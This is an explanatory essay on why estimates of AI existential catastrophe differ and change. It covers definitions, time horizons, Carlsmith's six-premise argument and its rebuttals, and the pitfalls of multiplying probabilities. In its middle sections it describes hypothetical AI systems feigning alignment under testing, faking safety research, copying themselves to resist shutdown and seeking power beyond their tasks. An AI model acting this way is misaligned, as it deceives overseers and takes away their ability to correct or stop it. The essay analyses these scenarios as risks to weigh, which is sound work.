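# Why estimates of AI catastrophe rise and fall: the arguments, the rebuttals, and how to judge a change of mind

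## What does a probability of AI catastrophe refer to?

P(doom) is informal shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers, company heads and public officials give these estimates in interviews and on social media, usually as a single percentage. Many revise them as AI advances, as AI systems misbehave or improve, and as governments act or fail to act. Recorded estimates range from below 0.01% to above 99.9%. Much of that range comes from real disagreement about where AI is heading, but some of it comes from people using P(doom) to answer different questions. Judging whether someone has changed their mind requires separating these two causes.

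The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years working on pretraining (the first stage of building a language model), first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him and gave an estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for the problem.

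Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios describes an online panic and attributes part of it to a difference in how insiders and outsiders use language. People inside an AI company may use a 10% p(doom) to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a failure rate from an aircraft maker.

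Both men were talking about superintelligence, which does not exist yet: AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards a version that improves itself. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction, and that the worst they can do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. Hubinger likewise called the risk from today's models low, and Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that his figure was a personal view which Anthropic had not adopted.

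Hubinger says nobody can yet align such a system. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. It becomes harder once systems perform tasks that their creators cannot fully understand or predict, because people can no longer simply check the work.

"Existential catastrophe" covers more than human extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes AI existential safety as a field that aims to prevent risks with moral significance comparable to or greater than that of human extinction. A permanent dictatorship can qualify even if everyone survives.

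The first known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason in explicit probabilities. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* calls it an inside joke from those years. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the most cited researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of the risks. By then it no longer had a single meaning. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, urged people worried about AI to drop the term, in part because it could refer to death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level in all areas), death shortly after superintelligence, or "like 10 other things".

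### Which outcome counts as doom

The same Axios article lists Hinton's 10% to 20% alongside Elon Musk's "as high as 20%" and a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton's figure is for human extinction, while Amodei's, from September 2025, is for things going "really, really badly", which would include many outcomes in which humanity survives. Because the two estimates refer to different outcomes, we can't tell from them which man is more worried.

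Paul Christiano has done more than most to avoid this confusion. He formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, and in April 2023 he published a separate probability for each of several outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets them out with diagrams:

- AI takeover: 22%. This consists of 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build, and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build.
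- Most humans dead within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%. Of this, 11% comes from takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism.
- Humanity's future "irreversibly messed up" within the same ten years: 46%.

Christiano's 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without takeover, and 15% for futures that humanity spoils in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments made in a hurry. Adding the 22% for takeover to the 20% for most people dying would count the 11% for deaths through takeover twice. Subtracting the 20% from the 46% leaves a 26% probability that the future is ruined but most people are alive at the end of the decade. By "most" he meant more than half, so his probability that everyone dies can be no higher than 20%.

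Journalists have attributed two different probabilities of AI catastrophe to Christiano, and both fairly represent his opinions. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, took the figure from a podcast in which Christiano gave a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. In early May 2023, a British newspaper's headline put his estimate at 50%.

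Christiano warned that he gives different numbers on different days, usually without having seen any new evidence. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He asked readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure. Even a jump from 33% to 66% in his estimate might therefore be noise.

Even a careful list of outcomes leaves some cases hard to classify. *Taboo P(doom)* objects to using one term for both the death of everyone and a future in which every person born lives a very good life but humanity misses 99.99% of the value it could have had. A total utilitarian, who counts the happy lives that never come about as a loss, may find the second nearly as bad as the first, while many other people would call it a good outcome. So two forecasters who expect the same events can report different probabilities because their ethics differ. One reader of Christiano's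 numbers raised another case, in which an immortal dictator rules for a thousand years before humanity recovers. That future is clearly not good, but it isn't irreversible.

### By when

Coxon's "end of the decade" means roughly 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. A person could consistently agree with Hubinger and think Coxon's deadline very unlikely if they expect nearly all of the danger to fall after 2030.

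Estimates cover different periods, and some reports omit the period. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives Hinton's 10% to 20% as the chance of extinction within three decades, while Axios gives the same percentages without a period. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2023 about the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI ever kills everyone.

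How much this matters is easy to work out under a crude assumption. If the risk is the same in every decade, and we call it *h*, then the risk over *n* decades is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

A 10% risk per decade comes to about 27% over thirty years and 65% over a century. Conversely, a 10% to 20% risk over thirty years is about 3.5% to 7% per decade. By this calculation, Hubinger is more worried than Hinton, although his "more than 10%" looks lower.

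That assumption is poor, because most people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of AGI or superintelligence. If the first such system could seize power quickly, the chance of doom in the few years after its arrival would be close to the chance of doom ever, and choosing a longer period would hardly change the estimate. Someone who thinks that today's language models are a dead end, but that real AGI will be hard to align, can give a very low probability of doom by 2030 and a high one by 2100.

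In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and put the probability of extinction by 2050 at at least 9%. A listener who objected gave a p(doom) of 60% and put extinction by 2050 at 10%. They nearly agree about the risk by 2050, but their p(doom) figures differ by a factor of five.

### What the speaker assumes

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a figure of 50%. It was a conditional estimate: it applies if someone creates superintelligence. To turn it into an unconditional one, a listener also needs the probability that someone does. Writing *S* for "someone builds superintelligence" and reading the vertical bar as "given that",

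P(doom) = P(*S*) × P(doom | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(doom | not *S*).

If AI catastrophe without superintelligence is very unlikely, the second product is close to zero. Someone who accepted Irving's 50% and thought superintelligence was 20% likely in the next ten years would then put the chance of catastrophe in that decade at 10%, about the low end of Hubinger's estimate.

In September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano said he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it and do so without more robust alignment than now exists. Although this sounds far gloomier than the 22% chance of AI takeover he gave in 2023, the two are consistent if he expects alignment to improve in time, or expects nobody to build superintelligence until it does.

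Estimates also depend on how much effort people make to prevent a catastrophe, though speakers seldom mention this condition. Christiano's 2023 figures allowed for the precautions he expected people to take. In the discussion that followed, he said that with no effort to avoid takeover, his 15% for systems built by humans would be more like 50%, and that if nobody ever made any effort, eventual takeover would be perhaps 80% to 90% likely. He added that "no effort" was not a fully coherent scenario, since firms want products that work and will do some of the necessary work anyway. The person he was arguing with put the risk above 95% if whatever measures people tried turned out to be inadequate. Part of the gap between 50% and 95% therefore came from the different conditions. Christiano thought the rest was real disagreement, because he was much less sure than his opponent that the technical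 problem is hard.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, warns of a related confusion. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. Listeners who mistake the second view for the first may give up, which would make a preventable disaster more likely.

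### Whose opinions are in the number

Hinton's estimates are the best-known example of the last ambiguity. In June 2024 he answered questions at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. He said he thought the existential risk was above 50%, but did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He put the figure at 10% to 20% when he took into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

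The higher number is Hinton's independent impression, which is what he would believe based on the arguments alone. The lower number is his all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to what other people believe. Press reports in 2026 repeat the lower number, usually without the higher one.

A weighted average is one simple way to adjust one's own estimate for other people's views. Suppose Hinton's own view is 50% and everyone else's is 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey. He then reaches 10% by giving his own judgement a ninth of the weight, and 20% by giving it a third. These weights are only an illustration, but they show how much a person has to defer to others to move that far.

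Hinton would be equally honest in giving either figure. His independent impression shows where his own reasoning leads. There is a good case for using his all-things-considered estimate to decide what to do, since clever people have drawn different conclusions from the same arguments. But an all-things-considered estimate can rise just because someone's colleagues have become more frightened, even if that person has learned nothing about AI.

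### One set of beliefs, three headlines

A hypothetical researcher has the following beliefs. There is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2045. If that happens, there is a 40% chance that humanity soon and permanently loses control. If humanity loses control, there is a 50% chance that everyone dies soon afterwards. For simplicity, she sees no other way for AI to cause a catastrophe.

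If asked how dangerous superintelligence would be, she answers 40%. If asked for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, she multiplies by the 60% and answers 24%. If asked whether AI will kill everyone, she halves that and answers 12%. These answers are consistent because they address different questions. Suppose a colleague gives 20% as his unconditional estimate of extinction over the same period. He is more worried than she is, because her comparable figure is 12%, though he might seem half as worried to someone who compared his 20% with her 40%.

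If she then raises her probability of superintelligence from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else, her probability of catastrophe rises from 24% to 36% and her probability of extinction from 12% to 18%. Her probability of catastrophe given superintelligence stays at 40%. A reporter who had published the 40% in January and the 18% in June would say she had become less worried, when her probability of extinction had risen by half.

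Differences in definition cannot explain the whole published range. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below 0.01% in April 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, said 70% to 80% in April 2025. In September 2026 Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Many specialists are closer to LeCun. Three of the five experts The Conversation consulted said AI poses no existential risk, and some critics hold that the numbers are meaningless. Changing the definition moved the imaginary researcher's figure by a factor of a little over three. LeCun's and Yampolskiy's figures differ by a factor of about ten thousand, and most of that difference has to come from what they believe about AI.

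## What are the arguments for a high estimate, and how are they answered?

People who give high estimates mostly rely on an argument with five steps. First, people build AI that surpasses them at the skills that bring power. Second, training gives that AI goals its makers did not intend. Third, power is useful for most such goals, so the AI seeks it. Fourth, people fail to stop it. Fifth, the loss of control is permanent. Anyone who gives this kind of catastrophe a very low probability has to reject one step almost entirely or seriously doubt several.

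Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make the bluntest argument for a high estimate. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) calls MIRI probably the world's first organised group dedicated to preventing AI from destroying the world. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for the conclusion in its title. Soares is a little more cautious in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*: if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the book's reasons: AI progress has no ceiling at human level; the goals that developers specify in training won't remain the goals that matter once a system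 can rewrite itself; and engineers can't inspect a system's plans because they grow neural networks instead of designing them.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, reached a much lower number from a similar argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. He gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true.

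| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
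| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Doubling either of the two 40% premises would be enough to do that. He considered all of these numbers uncertain. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

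### Will people build it?

LeCun's main objection is that language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, will never gain the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that human-level intelligence needs, however large they get. If he is right, much of the present alarm is about systems that won't reach human level. But he expects other designs to reach it eventually, so his objection is more a reason to think the danger is further off than to think there is none.

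His estimate is below 0.01%, and doubts about language models can't explain a number that small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) matches it with an illustrative scenario titled "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". The scenario and its inputs are the paper's own, but if the title describes his view, his optimism is mostly about alignment.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "smarter than human" means much. He argues that intelligence is not one quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. Any intelligent system, in his view, is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever one thinks of the word. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor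 explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given benchmark. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at forecasting and writing sonnets.

Alexander has the better argument about the word. The single factor is weaker evidence about the future, because developers train most of these models in similar ways on similar data, and that alone would make their abilities rise together. Pinker's point about experiments also still holds. Carlsmith concedes much the same, noting that an AI trying to improve itself may need more computing power, more data, and trial and error in the real world, some of which is slow.

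The argument does not require superintelligence, though. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity might survive, one of which is that the science proves too difficult. They respond in part that even AI of roughly human intelligence could threaten humanity's survival. Carlsmith's definition does not require superintelligence either, since his systems only need to outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that matter.

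How soon this might happen is a separate question. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the letter to Pinker, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. So even someone who takes the danger seriously can think there is a 25% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2045. Humanity could also decide not to build such systems, but Cappelen and colleagues think the whole world would have to agree, even though each country has an interest in having the benefits.

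### Does AI have goals at all?

In January 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, but it was never released. Gowers mainly argued that AI could not want to kill us unless it had wants, and that it wasn't clear it had any.

Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, no longer thinks much of the arguments he once made against worrying about the risk. He describes any big controversy as a series of layers, where layer 1 is the arguments that first come to mind, layer 2 is the common rejoinders to them, and so on. He now places his old objections in layer 1 and compares them to climate deniers' talking points that a two-second search would answer. He says he had avoided the subject partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. That changed when he agreed to advise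 a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety and decided he ought to think harder about the risk. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day. He hasn't become a pessimist, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He asks only that people who dismiss the risk for layer-1 reasons find answers to the layer-2 rejoinders.

The argument about wants is usually answered by restating the case for risk without the word "want". Carlsmith's premises include nothing about feelings or desires. They require a system that makes plans in pursuit of an objective and carries them out. A chess program can beat nearly everyone without any desire to win.

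Greater intelligence doesn't correct a bad objective. Carlsmith's example is a program whose objective is to lose at chess. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at losing, and its objective stays the same even after it learns what people mean by "good".

The objection still has defenders, including the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who answers the title question of *What Does AI Want?* with "nothing much". It can also be made in terms of planning rather than wanting, since useful AI may not need to plan very much. Carlsmith puts a 20% chance on his second premise being false, mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems could do most of the work. Whether they will depends on what companies find profitable to build, which can be studied without a theory of what machines want.

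### Will the goals be the wrong ones?

Developers build a modern AI by searching for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour. They don't write its objectives directly, so whatever objectives it ends up with are a by-product of that search. Many different objectives could produce the same good score in training but lead to different actions elsewhere.

The rebuttal, which Alexander makes in *My AI Opinions*, is that alignment looks more tractable than people feared. Early writers worried that nobody could specify the full complexity of human values to a machine, but language models seem to have learned those values from text. Companies can draw on that knowledge by having one AI grade another's behaviour against a set of principles. Training on a few cases may also affect behaviour well beyond them. In research on "emergent misalignment", training a model to behave badly in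 one narrow area made it behave badly in others too. Alexander infers that "good by human standards" is a prominent direction inside these models, so pushing a model that way on a few matters also shifts much of its other behaviour.

But developers can only reward the behaviour they see. An AI that has a long-term objective and understands it is being tested does best by acting as an aligned one would. Rewarding good behaviour then selects for both honest systems and dishonest ones that are willing to wait. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but doesn't treat it as the default, because such deception is a fairly specific behaviour, it requires a system that cares whether it is deployed, and testers will be looking for it. He also thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

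Alexander's other hope is that AI could solve alignment. If the least intelligent system that could do this is no smarter than the best human researchers, companies could run millions of copies of it before anyone builds a system capable of taking over. But such a system might itself be misaligned and deliberately fail while pretending to work on the problem. Alexander answers that a misaligned AI would need alignment research too, to ensure that its successor shares its goals. It would have to do the real research in secret while faking the version it shows to people, which is harder than just doing poor work. This argument is clever, but it assumes that people could catch the fakery.

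He defines a "point of no return" as the moment after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encourage, he thinks the first AIs past that point would have a 50% chance of wanting to eliminate humans. With companies' current efforts, he puts the chance at 20%. So in his view, those efforts remove more than half of the danger at this step. He adds that most specialists who know the techniques in depth are more pessimistic than he is, and that he may not understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

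### Why would it want power?

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why a utility maximiser, an agent that always does whatever gets it the most of what it values, would come into conflict with almost everyone. Nearly any resource would help it at least a little, so it has reason to control nearly every resource, and so does every other maximiser. In the paper's example, a maximiser that wants everything to be red would come into conflict with one that wants everything to be a cube, even though their goals seem compatible because everything could be a red cube.

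People matter to the agent's plans because they use resources and might try to shut it down, so it could harm them without hating them. In its problem statement, quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), MIRI confidently predicts that misaligned superintelligence "will be motivated to take actions that disempower and wipe out humanity".

The argument that an AI will seek power is sound for a maximiser with an open-ended goal, but most goals that people have, or give to their tools, are limited. An AI that has to book a flight by Friday has no use for a factory, and being cleverer would only help it book the flight more quickly. A pessimist who predicts a power grab has to explain why AI systems would come to have goals large and lasting enough to make one worthwhile.

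There are two decent explanations for why AI systems might seek power. Customers will pay for systems that can run a company or a research programme for years, and those jobs call for long-term goals. Selection also plays a part, because a system that accumulates resources is more likely to be around and influential in twenty years than one that finishes its task and stops. Neither makes a power grab certain, but Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* deployed systems will seek power on a large scale. He gives it 65%, and he deliberately avoids relying on utility maximisation. Yudkowsky and Soares need something closer to "nearly any superhuman system would", and this difference accounts for much of the gap between Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% and their near-certainty.

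### Why not switch it off?

Switching off a misbehaving computer is easy if people notice the problem early, the program runs in one place, and everyone involved wants it off. Carlsmith describes how each condition could fail. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because an open grab for power wouldn't yet be worth the risk of getting caught. It might have made so many copies of itself that removing them would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. And people may know about the danger and carry on anyway, because a competitor would gain if they held back.

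He compares that last failure to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

Carlsmith also gives examples of restraint. Nuclear accidents led some countries, including the United States, to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than they should have, and people have largely refrained from human cloning. He finds it plausible that AI systems will cause a series of worsening incidents, such as stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people will contain each one and tighten the rules afterwards. That is why he gives only a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, would escalate to the loss of everything.

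This hope depends on incidents that frighten people but are survivable. Alexander gives a 50% chance that a warning shot, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as 11 September did, will come before the point of no return. An AI smart enough to be very dangerous may also be smart enough to wait until it is likely to succeed. But most AI systems can expect their makers to replace them fairly soon, so one might rationally act now even if it will probably fail.

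Cappelen and colleagues object to relying on detection indefinitely. They argue that more powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, but that there are limits to how reliable people can make those safeguards. They consider a period of a few thousand years, over which even a very small annual chance of failure adds up. The objection is much weaker if the safeguards only need to last ten years while researchers work on alignment.

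#### Many AIs

One objection to a high estimate is that other AIs might stop any single AI from taking over. Carlsmith agrees that the world would be better defended against a power-seeking system than it is today, since other AI systems would help detect and resist it. But a balance of power between AIs wouldn't necessarily include humans. He points out that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with us.

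This rebuttal works only if a good share of the AIs are aligned with us. If every leading company uses similar training methods and those methods share a flaw, the AIs we rely on for protection will have the same flaw as the AI they are meant to stop. People who are pessimistic about alignment therefore shouldn't take much comfort from the number of AIs, though they need reassurance more than optimists do.

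#### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", argue that inventing a technology is very different from using it throughout society. Organisations take decades to rebuild their work around a new technology, which gives laws and habits time to adapt.

Alexander accepts most of this and still isn't reassured. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. He thinks AI will spread faster, partly because it can do much of the work of installing itself. His median estimate is ten years from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them, but only four years from the same starting point to AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. If both medians are about right, superhuman AI will exist while most offices are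 still adopting less capable AI.

Whether that is dangerous depends on what an AI needs to take over. If it needs factories, robots and control of the economy, slow adoption protects people, and Alexander gives a one-in-four chance that the point of no return comes more than 50 years after AGI. If it only needs to be extremely persuasive, it could take over from inside a laboratory. He admits that his figures for this are "hand-wavey". Slow adoption is a strong argument against forecasts of near-term upheaval and a good reason to lower an estimate for the next decade, but it protects people less the more an AI can do without anyone adopting it.

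### Would it be permanent, and would it be bad?

Carlsmith gives his last premise a 95% probability but says he hasn't thought about it very much. The main reason to doubt it is that AI systems might use the power they took well, either because sufficiently intelligent minds arrive at the same values or because the systems are conscious and happy. He considers the first reason poor and leaves the second mostly open. He is concerned about AI taking power from people against their will, and he allows that choosing to share power with AI could turn out to be right.

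Definitions affect the estimate most here. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as catastrophes, but not a future in which AI systems rule politically and leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Someone who shares that view could accept Carlsmith's probabilities for his first five premises but put the last one well below his 95%.

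The claim that the catastrophe would be permanent also needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the question of how the disaster begins from the question of why the remaining chances of survival or restoration would be insufficient. Extinction is obviously permanent. For a takeover that leaves billions of people alive, the best argument is that an AI with long-term goals would keep adding to its power. Carlsmith suggests this as a reason to doubt that any truce between people and misaligned AI would last.

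### Catastrophe without a rogue AI

None of the argument so far covers a person who sets out to kill with an AI's help. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. (Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and founded the institute that Gowers advises.) They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, which gives five types with a story for each:

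- Nobody intends it. Robots take over the economy and gain legal rights, machines outbid people for farmland, and most people starve.
- A state intends it. Rival countries hand their defence to drones with automatic rules for retaliation, and small violations escalate into a global war.
- An institution intends it. Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease as a last resort.
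- Individuals intend it. Small groups who want humanity to end use AI to plan and rehearse an attack.
- The AI itself intends it.

Only the last is the familiar story of an AI that turns on people. Critch and Tsimerman count a war as intentional even if it was meant to kill only some people but ended up killing nearly all. In the three cases of deliberate human violence, an AI could do exactly what its user asks. Better alignment might even make it carry out such requests more reliably, unless developers also align it to refuse them.

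Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that history shows the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. This is a reasonable objection to the focus on rogue machines, as they intended, but a limited argument against a high estimate, because the people who control AI may cause the catastrophe.

A better reply is that killing everyone is extraordinarily difficult and plots need accomplices. Alexander compares a company head who secretly makes an AI loyal to himself with a hospital head who gets doctors to murder his political enemies through deliberate medical errors, since too many people would have to go along with either plot. He finds a government plot more frightening. On biological weapons, he expects companies to train their own models heavily against helping. He also expects governments to ban freely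 downloadable models after the first warning shot, if such models haven't already disappeared because of their cost.

Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to their stories and don't claim that any of them will happen. They wrote the stories to answer people who ask "but how?", and they succeeded. But the stories shouldn't raise anyone's estimate by much, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told.

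Alexander sees a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as partial misalignment, a regime with abhorrent values, a nuclear war or a man-made disease. If AI gets that far, the chance of one or the other is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, and slightly more than half of that comes from outcomes other than elimination by AI.

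### Multiplying the steps

To see how the arithmetic behaves, it helps to use a shorter chain with made-up numbers. Say there is a 0.8 probability that people build superhuman AI; 0.4 that it then has unintended goals that make power worth seeking; 0.5 that people then fail to stop it; and 0.7 that the loss is permanent. This gives

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.112, or 11.2%.

Someone who becomes more worried about alignment and raises the second factor by half, from 0.4 to 0.6, also raises the result by half, to 16.8%. Critics think something is wrong when four factors that each amount to "maybe" or "probably" produce an estimate that amounts to "probably not".

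In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities can make the event look too unlikely. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was under 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method gave him 25%, while prediction markets gave him 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

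One surprising result doesn't refute a method. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so the problem is with the numbers people put into it. Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people have to estimate each probability as if all the earlier steps had happened, which they find hard to imagine.

The size of this error can be worked out. Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with even odds. If it is hard, the AI has dangerous goals with probability 0.7, and people fail to stop it with probability 0.8. If it is easy, those numbers are 0.1 and 0.2. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, the same as the middle factors in the chain above. But the chance of both happening is

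½ × (0.7 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.29,

and not 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The complete chain then comes to 16.2% instead of 11.2%. An AI with dangerous goals is evidence that alignment was hard, and in that world people are also worse at stopping it. The right value for "people fail to stop it" was 0.725 all along.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities causes a second error. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises a blogger who reached a low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of five stages. Five stages at 90% each give 59%, and five at 80% each give about a third. Anyone who hesitates to go above 80% can therefore lower the probability of any conclusion by splitting the argument into more stages. Carlsmith knew of this problem and redid his six-premise estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. He got about 5% again, though he conceded that this was a weak check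 because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Other routes to disaster also raise the estimate. Carlsmith considers the product of his six premises' probabilities a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because some of them could happen without all six premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two for those, and the risk from misuse would be additional. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accounts for other routes by splitting the total into existential outcomes that involve a specified AI-driven catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of power.

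Suppose the chain gives 11.2%, deliberate misuse 3%, and gradual loss of power 5%. The total can't be lower than the largest of these or higher than their sum, so it lies between 11.2% and 19.2%. If the three are independent, it is 18.2%. Someone who gives only the chain's 11.2% as their p(doom) leaves out up to 8 percentage points of risk that they believe in.

That supports the critics, but listing more routes to catastrophe can bias an estimate upwards, just as listing more necessary steps can bias it downwards. People who won't go above 90% for a necessary step often won't go below 2% for a far-fetched scenario either. Ten independent scenarios at 2% each give an 18% chance that at least one happens.

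Multiplying probabilities does not always produce a low estimate of risk. For Cappelen and colleagues, humanity survives if any one of four layers of protection holds: the science proves too hard, the world bans the research, the AI's goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these survival stories to rule out a significant risk. But if the layers fail independently and each has a 68% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is only about 1%, and 68% is not an unreasonable level of confidence. If each has a 30% chance of working, the risk rises to 24%. Their conclusion therefore requires the layers to be individually weak or likely to fail together, so it rests more on their objections to each layer than on the four-layer structure.

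Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, claims that multiplication has misled people in the opposite direction, by hiding how many low-risk worlds there are. A single very low factor makes the product low. If each of four independent factors is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, each averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 6.25%. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, 11 have a risk below 1%, while the one with 0.9 throughout has a risk of 66% and supplies about two-thirds of the average. Bates is right that on these assumptions we probably live in a low-risk world. But the overall probability is still 6.25%, and decisions about how much to spend on prevention should use that number. His argument also needs the uncertainties to be largely independent, and the example of hard and easy alignment shows why they may not be.

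Multiplying the probabilities of steps, as people usually do it, tends to understate the risk, mostly because they forget to assume the earlier steps have happened when estimating later ones, and because they leave out other routes to catastrophe. In these examples, the estimate rises from 11.2% to 16.2% if only the first mistake is corrected, and to 18.2% if only the second is. Neither correction is nearly large enough to turn 5% into 95%. Someone who believes the chance is above 90% has to believe that nearly every step is close to certain, and has to defend that step by step.

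### Which news bears on which step

| News | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| AI models improve faster or slower; chips run short; AI takes over more AI research | Whether and when people build superhuman AI |
| Tests catch models deceiving their developers; a training method proves to prevent it | Whether AI has unintended goals |
| AI systems acquire money, computers or access that their tasks don't require, or leave them alone | Whether those goals make power useful |
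| People contain an accident and tighten the rules; governments sign or abandon a treaty; a company releases a system despite warnings | Whether people stop it |
| Armies, farms and factories come to run without human workers | Whether the loss is permanent |
| AI makes weapons easier to produce; defences against epidemics improve | Deliberate misuse |

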